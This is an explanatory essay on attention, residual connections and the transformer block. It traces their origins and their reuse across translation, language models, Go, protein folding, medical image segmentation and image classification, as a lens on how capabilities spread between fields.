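# Transformers, residual connections and attention across fields, and what their reuse shows about how fast capabilities spread

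## Attention, residual connections and the transformer block

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that a computer tunes until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. Engineers build these networks largely from reusable components whose definitions don't refer to any particular data. Two of these components are attention, which came out of machine translation, and the residual connection, which came out of image recognition. The transformer block combines them into a larger unit. All three are now used in systems that write text, label images, predict protein structures, forecast the weather, control robots and analyse genomes.

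That history bears on how soon an AI ability that appears in one field will appear in others. If fields share their components, abilities might spread about as fast as the components do, but that depends on what the components contribute and what each field still has to build for itself.

### Vectors, layers and tokens

Networks operate on vectors, which are ordered lists of numbers. A layer turns vectors into new ones, typically by multiplying each by a matrix (a grid of parameters) and then applying a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Stacking layers gives a deep network. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole stack as a single function φ of an input x, with θ standing for all the parameters.

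Training adjusts θ. A loss function L measures how far the outputs lie from the right answers, for instance by squaring the difference. The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, gives for each parameter the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. The computer then moves all of them a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

θ_new = θ − η ∇L(θ)

The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Training repeats this step over very many examples, and the procedure is the same for sentences as for satellite readings.

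Architecture matters because two designs may both be able to represent a solution, yet only one may reach it with the data and computing time available. A classical theorem of Cybenko, which Halverson reviews, shows that a network with one wide enough hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded region as closely as one likes. But the theorem doesn't limit how many units that takes or guarantee that gradient steps will find the right parameters.

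The designs discussed here take their input as tokens. A token is one unit of input turned into a vector, such as a piece of a word, a patch of an image, an amino acid or a stretch of time. For text, a program splits the passage into fragments and looks up a learned vector for each. For an image, it cuts the picture into squares and multiplies each square's list of pixel values by a learned matrix. Turner (2023) notes in *An Introduction to Transformers* that researchers previously needed separate architectures for images, sequences and unordered sets, whereas a transformer accepts anything that can be cut into tokens, including a mixture of several kinds of data.

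### Attention as a weighted average

Attention updates each token with information from the others. Multiplying a token's vector by three learned matrices yields three further vectors, which the field calls a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the network compares its query with the key of every token in the input, turns the comparisons into weights, and averages the values under those weights. For all tokens at once:

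Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values, and d is the number of entries in each query or key. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, where a dot product is the sum of the products of matching entries. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to one. It replaces each score s with exp(s) and divides by the sum of the exponentials in the row.

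Consider an example with three tokens and a single query, (1, 0), so d = 2. The keys are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The values would normally be vectors too, but here they are the single numbers 1, 2 and 4 to keep the arithmetic short.

| Key | Dot product with the query | Divided by √2 | Exponential | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
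| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.40 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0.71 | 2.03 | 0.40 | 4 | 1.60 |
| Sum | | | 5.06 | 1.00 | | 2.40 |

The output is about 2.40. The second token's key has nothing in common with the query, but the token still gets half the weight of each of the others. The output must also fall between 1 and 4. The monograph *Attention Mechanisms in Neural Networks* (2026) proves more generally that attention can only interpolate between the values it receives, so a network needs another component to make anything new from them.

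An ordinary layer mixes its inputs in proportions that stay fixed once training ends, whereas attention computes the proportions afresh for every input. Halverson illustrates this with the word "bank", which starts with the same vector in every sentence. After attention, its vector depends on whether "river" or "deposit" is nearby.

Dividing by √d keeps the attention scores from growing with the length of the query and key vectors. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) reasoned that if the entries of queries and keys are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. With d = 64, as in their model, scores typically differ by around 8, and exp(8) is nearly 3,000, so one token would take almost all the weight. Softmax would then hardly respond to small changes in the scores, and its gradient would be close to zero. Dividing by √64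 = 8 reduces the gap to 1 and the ratio of weights to about 2.7. They suspected that these small gradients were why unscaled attention had done worse with long vectors, and the scaling has stayed in the formula since.

### From translation to the Transformer

In 2014 a typical neural translation system had an encoder, which read the source sentence word by word and compressed it into one vector, and a decoder, which wrote the translation from that vector. The vector was the same length whether the sentence had five words or fifty. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, instead kept a separate vector for every source word and had the decoder compute a new weighted average of these vectors for each word it produced.

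The two designs, an older one without attention and a newer one with it, were trained on the same English-to-French data with the same procedure. Their translations were scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with human reference translations on a scale from 0 to 100. With training sentences of up to 50 words, the older design scored 17.82 and the one with attention 26.75. Even when trained only on sentences of up to 30 words, the attention model scored 21.50, higher than the older design trained on the longer ones. This is fairly clean evidence that attention itself made the difference. Moses, a conventional phrase-by-phrase system and the field's best method at the time, still did better, scoring 33.30 on the same test against 28.45 for the attention model after a longer training run. The attention model scored higher than Moses (36.15 to 35.63) only on sentences with no words outside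 its vocabulary.

*Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) cites a mechanism comparable to attention in work by Schmidhuber from 1992. Vaswani and colleagues at Google instead built on the translation work, three years after it appeared. Until then, attention had nearly always been added to a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step, so that each step needs the result of the one before. They removed the recurrence. In their design, the Transformer, the queries, keys and values all come from the tokens of a single sequence (self-attention), and the computer can process all positions at the same time.

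On English-to-German translation, the larger version of the Transformer scored 28.4 BLEU, more than two points above the best earlier result. Training took three and a half days on eight graphics processors and, by the team's own estimate, about 30 percent of the computation used to train the previous record holder, a combination of several models.

The same paper contains the first small test of transfer. Vaswani and colleagues trained a four-layer Transformer, with little tuning, to mark the grammatical structure of English sentences. It scored 91.3 on the standard accuracy measure after training on only about 40,000 sentences, close to the 91.7 of the best specialised parser trained on the same data. Parsing is still a language task, so the result is little evidence of how the architecture would perform on images or proteins. The team said it planned to try images, audio and video, and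 it published its code.

### Assembling the block

A transformer block has two stages. The first uses attention to move information between tokens. Attention runs several times in parallel with different learned matrices, and each copy is called a "head". The 2017 model had eight heads with queries of 64 entries each. A version with a single large head scored 0.9 BLEU lower, and one with 32 small heads also did worse.

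The second stage is a small feed-forward network, which processes each token separately using the same parameters. In the 2017 model, it expanded each vector from 512 entries to 2,048, set negative entries to zero and compressed the result back to 512. This takes about 2.1 million parameters per block, twice as many as the attention matrices. Most of a block's parameters are therefore outside attention, as Joshi (2025) also notes in *Transformers are Graph Neural Networks*.

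Both stages have a residual connection around them, a path that adds the layer's input to its output:

y = x + F(x)

A residual connection computes y = x + F(x), where x is the input and F is the layer's computation. The layer therefore learns only a correction to x, and if F returns zeros, x passes through unchanged. Turner describes each stage as a mild adjustment, with many mild adjustments combining into a large one. Residual connections also help training, because the derivative of y with respect to x is 1 + F′(x), and the 1 lets the gradient pass back through the network even where F′ is tiny. Vaswani and colleagues adopted them from image recognition.

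The last ingredient is normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and then applies a learned scale and shift, so that numbers do not blow up as layers accumulate. In the arrangement now usual, the block reads:

x′ = x + Attention(Norm(x))

y = x′ + FeedForward(Norm(x′))

The 2017 version normalised after each addition instead. Since y has the same shape as x, blocks stack to any depth.

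Language models in 2026 still use a recognisable form of this block. *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026) describes the variant associated with Llama, Meta's family of language models. This variant has a normalisation that takes less computation (RMSNorm), groups of queries that share keys and values, a different way of marking position, and a feed-forward network with a multiplicative gate (SwiGLU). Residual connections still surround both stages.

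The block has changed little despite many attempts to improve it. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained 20 models of 1.2 billion parameters on the same data with the same settings. One used the unmodified Llama-style block, and the rest used published modifications of it. Across 12 benchmarks, only two modifications beat the unmodified block by a margin that remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and one of them failed to train at 3 billion parameters. None of the four changes to the residual connection helped, and three did clear harm. Replacing softmax with a function that does not force the weights to sum to one lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points. The team chose the modifications by hand and did not tune the settings for each, so some may work better than these results suggest.

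### Why the source of the tokens does not matter

Reordering the three tokens in the worked example leaves the output at 2.40, because a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. Similarly, in a whole block without a mask, shuffling the input tokens shuffles the output vectors in the same way and changes nothing else. The block therefore treats its input as a set. It has no rules specific to words, image patches or amino acids, so one design can serve for all of them.

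For most data, this insensitivity to order discards too much information. In Turner's example, "herbivores eat plants" and "plants eat herbivores" would have identical representations, and an image would be indistinguishable from the same patches in a random arrangement. The remedy is to supply each token's position explicitly. Vaswani and colleagues added to each token vector a set of sine and cosine values computed from the token's place in the sentence. Learned position vectors worked almost equally well (25.7 BLEU against 25.8 on their development data). *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that attention cannot replace this information where order matters.

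A transformer therefore receives geometric information mainly through position encodings. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) interprets the usual encodings as an implicit assumption that the tokens lie on a grid. Joshi prefers to call them hints, since the network can learn to ignore them and every token is still connected to every other, as in a complete graph. Different kinds of data need different hints, and designing them is often a substantial part of adapting a transformer to a new field, as is choosing the tokens, output stage and loss.

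Deep language models that generate text from left to right are an exception to the rule about order, because they can work without position encodings. During training, these models hide later tokens by setting their scores to minus infinity before the softmax. The first token can then attend only to itself, the second to the first two tokens, and so on, which provides information about order. *Why Are Positional Encodings Nonessential for Deep Autoregressive Transformers?* (2025) explains why this is enough for deep models but not for a single masked layer, whose output at the last position is the same for any arrangement of the earlier tokens. Models without the mask still need position encodings.

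### The cost of comparing everything with everything

For an input of n tokens, each attention head computes n² scores in every layer, so doubling the input length quadruples the work. A thousand tokens require a million scores, and a hundred thousand tokens require ten billion.

This trade-off was favorable in 2017. An attention layer takes on the order of n²d operations and a recurrent layer nd², where d is now the length of the token vectors, so attention takes roughly n/d times as many. With vectors of 512 entries, attention needs roughly a tenth as many operations as recurrence for a 50-token sentence, but almost 200 times as many for a 100,000-token document.

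The amount of computation attention requires also affects what counts as a token. According to Quanta Magazine's *Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?*, the Google researchers who adapted the transformer to images ruled out attention between individual pixels because it required too much computation. They used squares instead, by default 16 pixels on a side. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, which would require about 2.5 billion attention scores. Dividing it into 196 squares reduces that number to 38,416.

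For language models with long inputs, the problem has become serious enough to prompt changes to attention itself. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) surveys the replacements. Sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens. Linear attention and the related state space models compress the past into a fixed-size summary, but lose direct access to individual tokens. Hybrids combine these with the original mechanism. One hybrid, Jamba, has about one layer of full attention for every seven state-space layers. Across 59 model releases up to September 2026, the survey finds that designs are growing more varied and hybrids more common. Direct lookup of earlier tokens is still used among the strongest open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). By 2026, "attention" refers to a family of mechanisms, and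 a field that adopts it may well use a different one from that in the formula above.

### Inductive bias

An inductive bias is an assumption about the data built into an architecture. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues, 2018) defines it as whatever leads a learning algorithm to prefer one solution over another independently of the data it has observed. Convolution and recurrence, the older alternatives to attention, have strong inductive biases. Convolution, long the standard for images, slides one small filter across a grid, which reflects the assumptions that neighbouring pixels are related and that an edge can be detected the same way anywhere in the image. Recurrence applies one rule at every step of a sequence, on the assumption that order matters and that recent inputs are the easiest to use. The table lists the biases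 that Battaglia and colleagues identify for these two layers alongside the computational requirements that Vaswani and colleagues calculated, where k is the filter width.

| Layer | Which elements interact | Built-in assumption | Order of calculation per layer | Steps linking the most distant elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Neighbours on a grid | Locality; patterns keep their meaning when they move | k·n·d² | n/k, or log n with spaced-out filters |
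| Recurrence | Each step with the previous one | Sequence; the same rule at every step | n·d² | n |
| Attention | Every element with every other | Very little beyond the position information supplied | n²·d | 1 |

A correct assumption reduces the data a network needs, because the network doesn't have to learn what its designer already knew, but a wrong one keeps it from solutions it could otherwise have found. Attention builds in few assumptions. It can even imitate convolution, as Turner shows, if its weights come to depend only on the distance between tokens, but it has to learn that pattern from examples. Battaglia and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it is rational to trade data efficiency for flexibility when data and computing are cheap. That condition holds better in some fields than in others. There are billions of captioned photographs, but often far fewer laboratory measurements.

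### Four things that can spread

The statement that transformers have "spread to biology" could refer to any of four events, which differ greatly in the resources they require and in what they enable.

A component can spread by itself because its definition fits on a page and a competent programmer can implement it without obtaining anyone's data. *ViT-5* (2026), a redesign of the image transformer, adopted RMSNorm from language models and gained about 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. SwiGLU, which is equally routine in language models, lowered accuracy when the designers combined it with a scaling device that image transformers often use, so a component that is standard in one field may still need testing in another.

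A training recipe consists of the data and its preparation, the optimisation method, the schedule of learning rates, the safeguards against memorising the examples, and the compute, meaning the amount of calculation. In the 2017 experiments, removing dropout, a safeguard that zeroes random entries during training, lowered the BLEU score by 1.2 points, compared with 0.9 for reducing attention to a single head. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the three alterations that broke down at 3 billion parameters might have worked with different settings. When a component performs poorly in a new field, the recipe is always a possible cause.

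Trained weights are a model's parameters after training, and they store what the model has learned from its data. Before training, a transformer's parameters are random and contain no information about proteins or anything else. Many developers therefore start from a foundation model, which has been pretrained on a large general dataset, and fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset for their own purpose. If the foundation model's weights are open, a newcomer can skip the expensive pretraining.

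The last stage is a working capability in use, as when a forecasting office issues predictions from the system or a laboratory plans experiments around it. This requires testing under real conditions, a supply of current data, people who trust the output and sometimes a regulator's consent. Capability diffusion, the spread of an ability to do a task from one field or developer to others, mainly concerns this stage, and using attention does not guarantee that a field will reach it.

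A single date cannot describe how a component spreads, as machine translation shows. Attention entered the field in September 2014, in a model that scored below the phrase-based system on the full test. By June 2017 a model built around attention held the English-to-German record. Neither date establishes when translation services began to depend on it. Each of the seven cases that follow therefore gives three dates, as far as sources allow: when a field first used the component, when a system containing it matched the field's previous best method, and when people put the result to routine use. The transfer lag is the time from a component's publication in one field to its first published use in another. The adoption lag, which can be much longer, is the time from a method's publication to its routine use.

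## Residual connections: from image recognition to language models and medical scans

### Deeper networks that trained worse

By 2015 the best results on ImageNet came from networks of 16 to 30 layers. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), a paper from Microsoft, showed that adding more layers could make a network worse. The team trained convolutional networks of 18 and 34 layers to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. The 34-layer network's first guess was wrong for 28.54 percent of the validation images, compared with 27.94 percent for the 18-layer network. The 34-layer network also made more errors on the photographs it had trained on. A network that memorises its examples does well on those and badly on new ones, so memorisation could not be the cause.

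The result was odd because a 34-layer network could perform exactly as well as the trained 18-layer network if 18 of its layers were copied from that network and the other 16 returned their input unchanged. Training failed to find that solution or anything as good.

The team's remedy was a residual connection around each pair of layers, which added the pair's input to its output. They expected that layers would learn to output zero, leaving the input unchanged, more easily than they would learn to reproduce the input through a stack of non-linear operations. Networks with these connections became known as ResNets.

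| Layers | Error without the addition | Error with the addition |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

In this comparison the shortcuts added no parameters and almost no computation, so the difference at 34 layers comes from the shortcuts themselves. At 18 layers they barely changed the final error, but they made training faster.

On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, a plain network of 110 layers got more than 60 percent wrong. Residual connections made very deep networks trainable, and error fell from 8.75 percent at 20 layers to 6.43 percent at 110. More depth did not always help. A residual network with 1,202 layers fitted its training images almost perfectly but got 7.93 percent of new ones wrong, which the team attributed to overfitting.

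A combination of six residual networks, the deepest with 152 layers, won the 2015 ImageNet classification contest. Its top five guesses missed the correct label for only 3.57 percent of images. The team also replaced an older network with a 101-layer ResNet in an existing system for locating objects in photographs, and the standard score rose from 21.2 to 27.2. The ResNet had first been trained on ImageNet, so the system reused its learned features as well as its design.

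### What the addition does to the gradient

The usual explanation for the benefit concerns gradients. By the chain rule, the effect of an early layer on the loss includes the product of the slopes of all the layers after it. Suppose a network has 50 layers, each layer handles a single number, and each F has slope 0.1. Without the addition the product is

0.1⁵⁰ = 10⁻⁵⁰

and the early layers receive practically no training signal. With the addition, each factor becomes 1 + 0.1:

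1.1⁵⁰ ≈ 117

If the slopes alternate between 0.1 and −0.1, the factors nearly cancel:

(1.1 × 0.9)²⁵ = 0.99²⁵ ≈ 0.78

Even if all 50 slopes are −0.1, the product is about 0.005, which is small but usable. The addition replaces a product of numbers near zero with a product of numbers near one. The gradient's size can still vary widely, as the 117 shows, so deep networks still need normalisation and careful starting values. In a real network each slope is a matrix and the identity matrix replaces the 1, but the argument is the same.

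The arithmetic above shows how residual connections protect against vanishing gradients, but the ResNet team doubted that vanishing gradients had caused the failure they observed in 2015. Their plain networks already used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, and the gradients they measured were a healthy size. Training three times as long didn't fix the problem either. They conjectured that deep plain networks converge extremely slowly and left the reason for later work.

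Three months later the same researchers offered a fuller account. He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, pointed out that if nothing except addition lies on the shortcut, the output of any layer L equals the output of any earlier layer l plus the corrections made in between:

x_L = x_l + F(x_l) + … + F(x_{L−1})

When shortcuts pass their input through unchanged, information and gradients can travel between any two layers without passing through a weight. "Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks" tested whether this clear path mattered by obstructing it in a 110-layer network with 54 residual units. Halving the shortcut signal at each unit shrinks the direct contribution of the first unit's input to about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ of its original size by the end of the last unit. The network then failed to train or, when the output of each unit's layers was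 halved as well, reached 12.35 percent error, compared with 6.61 percent for the plain shortcut. Putting a small learned convolution on the path gave 12.22 percent. That convolution could have learned to pass its input through unchanged, so the altered network could represent everything the original could. It still had higher training error, which again points to a difficulty in finding good parameters.

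They then moved the normalisation and the non-linear rule off the main path and into F. A 1,001-layer network built this way reached 4.62 percent error. Most transformer blocks now also normalise inside each branch, which keeps the main path clear.

Theory gives the identity explanation some support. *Identity Matters in Deep Learning* (Hardt and Ma, 2016) proved that residual networks of any depth, if made only of linear layers, have no spurious local optima, which are solutions where training could settle even though a better one exists. The proof does not cover the nonlinear networks used in practice.

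### Who invented it

Who invented the residual connection is disputed, and the answer depends on what counts as the invention. In his 1991 thesis, Sepp Hochreiter diagnosed the vanishing gradient in recurrent networks and proposed a connection from a unit to itself with a fixed weight of one. In *Five Months in Munich*, a blog essay on Jürgen Schmidhuber's historical claims, akmaier calls this a foundational insight that Schmidhuber is right to highlight. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber built the connection into the long short-term memory network (LSTM), published in 1997, which carries a running state from one time step to the next. Wikipedia's article *Residual neural network* describes that state as a generalised residual connection.

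In May 2015, seven months before ResNet, Rupesh Srivastava, Klaus Greff and Schmidhuber applied the idea to the layers of an ordinary deep network in *Highway Networks* (2015). Their layer computes

y = (1 − g) x + g F(x)

where g is a gate between 0 and 1 that the network calculates from x. The ResNet paper cited this work as concurrent and listed differences. Its own shortcuts have no parameters and never close, and highway networks had not shown gains in accuracy beyond 100 layers.

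The Wikipedia article calls ResNet equivalent to a highway network with open gates. That is right if each term has its own gate and both gates equal one. In the coupled form above, the two weights always add up to one, so no value of g gives x + F(x). In the 2016 experiments, the best result with coupled gates was 8.70 percent error, against 6.61 percent without gates, and training failed when the gates' starting values were poorly chosen. A version that gated only the shortcut, and started with it almost fully open, had 6.91 percent error. ResNet's inventors ran these experiments, however. The highway group published its own comparison, with 50-layer networks on ImageNet, in *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation* (2016), which interprets both designs as refining one estimate over many layers.

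*Who invented deep residual learning?* (Schmidhuber, 2025) gives a timeline of the idea and notes that the most cited scientific article of the century so far is about residual learning. The additive path is older than ResNet, and Schmidhuber's group was the first to use a gated form of it in deep feedforward networks. In ResNet, Kaiming He and colleagues removed the gates and showed that the simpler version worked at 152 layers.

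The measured speed of transfer depends on which origin is chosen. The idea took 18 years to get from the LSTM to image recognition, then at most 18 months to get from ResNet to the Transformer.

### Into translation, Go and proteins

The Transformer adopted residual connections in June 2017. In October 2017, DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that used a deep stack of residual convolutional blocks to choose moves and evaluate positions. The first AlphaFold, which DeepMind entered in a 2018 protein-structure contest, used a deep residual network to predict distances between amino acids.

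F was attention or a feed-forward network in the first case and convolution in the other two. The addition works with all of them because it requires only that F return a vector of the same shape as its input. Most of the work on each system still had to be done separately. AlphaGo Zero needed a way to learn from games against itself, and AlphaFold needed a way to use the evolutionary record of related proteins.

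### Several streams instead of one

For a decade, designers changed F repeatedly and left the addition alone. One line of redesign widens the path. Zhu and colleagues proposed hyper-connections in 2024, in which each token has n parallel vectors, or streams, instead of one. If the rows of a matrix X hold the streams, a layer computes

X′ = H_res X + H_postᵀ F(H_pre X)

H_pre combines the streams into one vector, F processes that vector, H_post distributes the result back over the streams, and H_res mixes the streams with each other. F stays the same size, so the model can carry more information between layers with hardly any extra arithmetic.

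The trouble comes from H_res, because a signal passing through many layers is multiplied by one such matrix after another, and nothing keeps the product near the identity matrix. Amplifying a signal by only 14 percent per layer compounds to a factor of about 2,600 over 60 layers. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports peak amplification factors of about 3,000 in a language model with 27 billion parameters. The model's training loss surged after about 12,000 steps.

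Their solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), restricts H_res to matrices with no negative entries whose rows and columns each add up to one. Suppose two streams hold 10 and 2, and each keeps 0.7 of its own value and adds 0.3 of the other's. They become 7.6 and 4.4, so the values have mixed but the total is still 12. Multiplying two matrices of this kind gives another of the same kind, so the total stays the same through any number of layers.

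To obtain such a matrix, the program makes all the learned entries positive and then alternately rescales the rows and the columns, 20 times over. The result is approximate, and the largest amplification across the network was about 1.6. (Within weeks, *mHC-lite* (2026) argued that the 20 rounds were unnecessary.)

A model with mHC scored 51.0 on BBH, a collection of reasoning problems, and 53.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An otherwise identical model with ordinary residuals scored 43.8 and 46.7, and the unconstrained version scored 48.9 and 53.2. Most of the gain therefore came from having several streams, and the constraint mainly made training them stable. Training with four streams took 6.7 percent longer, even with special low-level code to reduce memory traffic.

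### Attention over earlier layers

On 16 March 2026 the Kimi Team at Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, published a different redesign in *Attention Residuals* (2026). Written out in full, the input to layer l of an ordinary residual network is the token's initial vector v₀ plus the outputs of all earlier layers:

h_l = v₀ + v₁ + … + v_{l−1}

Every term has weight one, whatever the token. The sum also tends to grow with depth, so later layers must produce ever larger outputs to have any influence on it. Attention Residuals (AttnRes) replace the fixed weights with learned ones:

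h_l = α₀v₀ + α₁v₁ + … + α_{l−1}v_{l−1}

α_i = exp(w_l · Norm(v_i)) / Σ_j exp(w_l · Norm(v_j))

This is the attention formula applied across layers instead of across tokens. The earlier outputs serve as values, and their normalised versions serve as keys. Each layer l has one learned query, w_l, which is the same for all tokens. The keys differ between tokens, so the weights do too. Training starts with w_l at zero, which initially gives every earlier output equal weight.

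This is consistent with the 2016 finding that weights on the shortcut do harm, because those weights multiplied at every layer along the path. Here layer l receives each earlier output directly, so only one weight applies to that output, however many layers lie between them.

Keeping every layer's output takes memory, and it also requires a lot of communication when a model is spread over many processors. The team's practical version, Block AttnRes, divides the network into about eight blocks, uses ordinary addition within each and applies attention only to the block totals. The team calculates that mHC with four streams typically moves 34 vectors' worth of data per token and layer, compared with 5.5 for Block AttnRes and 3 for an ordinary residual connection.

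The team trained models of five sizes with each design, using settings tuned for ordinary residuals. At the largest size, the loss was 1.719 with ordinary residuals, 1.693 with Block AttnRes and 1.694 with a simplified mHC. From the fitted curves, the team estimated that an ordinary model would need 1.25 times the compute to match Block AttnRes. Block AttnRes reportedly adds less than 4 percent to training time and less than 2 percent to the delay when the model runs, so its benefit outweighs the added time if the curves hold for much larger models.

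Access to distant layers evidently mattered more to the improvement than combining recent ones more precisely. The ordinary version of the model had a loss of 1.766, and attention over all earlier layers lowered it to 1.737. Learned weights that did not depend on the input gave 1.749. Restricting each layer to the eight most recent outputs and the initial vector gave 1.764, which removed nearly all of the benefit.

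The team also trained two models on 1.4 trillion tokens, each with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one token. Block AttnRes did better on 14 of 15 benchmarks and tied on the other. The largest gain was on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, where the score rose from 36.9 to 44.4. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it rose only from 73.5 to 74.6.

Zhao and colleagues also tested AttnRes in their comparison of published modifications, most of which did not carry over to models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. Their test was not an exact replication, because it started the queries at small random values instead of zero and divided the scores by √d, which Moonshot's design does not do. With that division, a query has to grow much larger before a layer can weight one source more heavily than another.

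*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), which describes a bilingual Russian and English model, reports that Block AttnRes lowered the loss by about 0.017 in models of 5 to 15 billion parameters and raised the English GSM8K score by 4.9 points. The drop in loss is close to the reductions of about 0.02 that Moonshot found in its smaller models, and the team that measured it has no stake in the method.

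mHC and AttnRes are unlikely to be the last redesigns of the residual connection. *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) describes ordinary residuals, mHC and AttnRes as different ways of storing and retrieving layer outputs. It proposes an alternative that keeps a fixed-size summary of the earlier outputs beside the ordinary residual stream. Models with this design predicted text better than models with any of the other three at both 400 million and 1.5 billion parameters.

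### Exchange between language-model developers

DeepSeek put its redesign, mHC, into production first. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on its next family of models, lists mHC among the components. On 27 July 2026, 19 weeks after AttnRes was published, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that uses the method. Raschka observes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that AttnRes was the only changed component not intended to improve efficiency. Moonshot's earlier Kimi Linear model, as released, used ordinary addition, and Moonshot trained separate models to test AttnRes. Raschka's notes place AttnRes in Kimi Linear, but a later explanation by Raschka corrects this.

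Companies also reused components designed by other companies. Kimi K3 had 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention, Moonshot's form of linear attention, and 24 layers of multi-head latent attention, a memory-saving design from DeepSeek. For K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November 2026, Moonshot replaced those 24 layers with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, in which a learned index picks at most 2,048 earlier tokens for each query. GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, combines attention designs from both companies with a four-stream mHC path.

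| Component | Developer and date | Use by another developer |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi Delta Attention | Moonshot, 2025 | GLM-5.3-Flash, 2026 |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | DeepSeek, 2025 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 |
| mHC | DeepSeek, December 2025 | GLM-5.3-Flash, 2026 |
| Attention Residuals | Moonshot, March 2026 | AliceAI-Foundation, November 2026 |

The new residual paths therefore reached a competitor's model within a year. These companies train similar models on similar data for the same benchmarks, and they publish formulas and often code, so they can adopt each other's components with little adaptation. They still have to pay for their own training. They also haven't settled on one residual path, since Moonshot uses AttnRes while DeepSeek and Z.ai use mHC. A component's presence in a strong model is weak evidence of its value, because dozens of other things changed in the same release.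 The controlled comparisons above are better evidence, and they show real but modest improvements.

### Attention Residuals in medical scans

Both redesigns have also been used outside language modelling. By August 2026, *Resource-efficient Semantic Coding Schemes with Manifold-constrained Hyper-connections* (2026) had applied mHC to networks that encode data for transmission. XAttnRes adapts AttnRes to medical image segmentation, where a program marks which pixels of a scan belong to an organ or a lesion. It appeared later in 2026 than AttnRes, so the transfer lag was under nine months.

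The formula had to be adapted for image segmentation. In a language model, every layer returns a vector of the same length for every token, so the outputs can be averaged directly. A segmentation network such as U-Net first shrinks the image in several stages while increasing the number of values stored at each position, and then enlarges it again, so its stages produce grids of different sizes. XAttnRes therefore resizes each earlier grid to match the current one and uses a learned projection to equalise the number of values per position before it computes the weights and takes the average.

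U-Net already has fixed skip connections that carry detail from the half that shrinks the image to the half that enlarges it. The developers tested XAttnRes both alongside these connections and as a replacement for them. They measured the results with Dice scores on Synapse, a public set of abdominal CT scans. The Dice score is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of their areas, here on a scale from 0 to 100. EMCAD is a newer and stronger network than U-Net.

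| Connections between the two halves | U-Net | EMCAD |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.70 | 75.47 |
| Fixed skip connections only | 76.25 | 83.63 |
| XAttnRes only | 76.31 | 83.45 |
| Both | 76.40 | 83.75 |

XAttnRes can replace the fixed connections and perform nearly as well, which is a useful finding about the mechanism. Added to existing systems, it improves U-Net by 0.15 points and EMCAD by 0.12, differences small enough that they could come from chance variation between training runs. By comparison, replacing U-Net with EMCAD gains more than seven points.

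The queries' starting values affected the score more than the component itself did. The U-Net with AttnRes scored 76.40 when its queries started at zero, as Moonshot recommends. Three common random schemes gave scores between 74.32 and 75.74, all below that of the unmodified U-Net. A team that copied the formula but missed this detail could have concluded that AttnRes harms segmentation.

The low overhead did not carry over to the smaller network either. The resizing and projection steps increased U-Net's parameters by about a fifth and its computation by about 15 percent, and the gains were at most 0.22 points on three further public datasets of polyps and skin lesions. A technique can spread quickly without bringing a large gain. AttnRes reached medical imaging in months, but a hospital already running EMCAD would have little reason to switch.

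## Images: a text architecture competes with convolution

The segmentation networks just described stayed convolutional and gained one attention mechanism. Researchers had been combining the two for photographs since at least 2018, either by adding attention to a convolutional network or by restricting attention to small neighbourhoods of pixels. In October 2020, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues at Google left the convolutions out. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, they trained a text transformer on photographs with as few changes as possible and called it the Vision Transformer (ViT). The transfer lag from the 2017 Transformer to images was therefore at most 18 months, but a pure transformer took more than three years to compete with the best image classifiers.

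### From photograph to tokens

The ViT cuts a 224-by-224 image into 196 patches. Each patch contains 768 numbers (three colour values for each of 16 × 16 pixels) and becomes one token, to which the network adds a learned position vector. The network also puts an extra class token at the front, which starts out the same for every image and gathers information from the patches through attention. A final layer predicts the label from this token alone. The layers in between are ordinary transformer blocks, and the two smaller ViTs take their dimensions from BERT, a Google language model.

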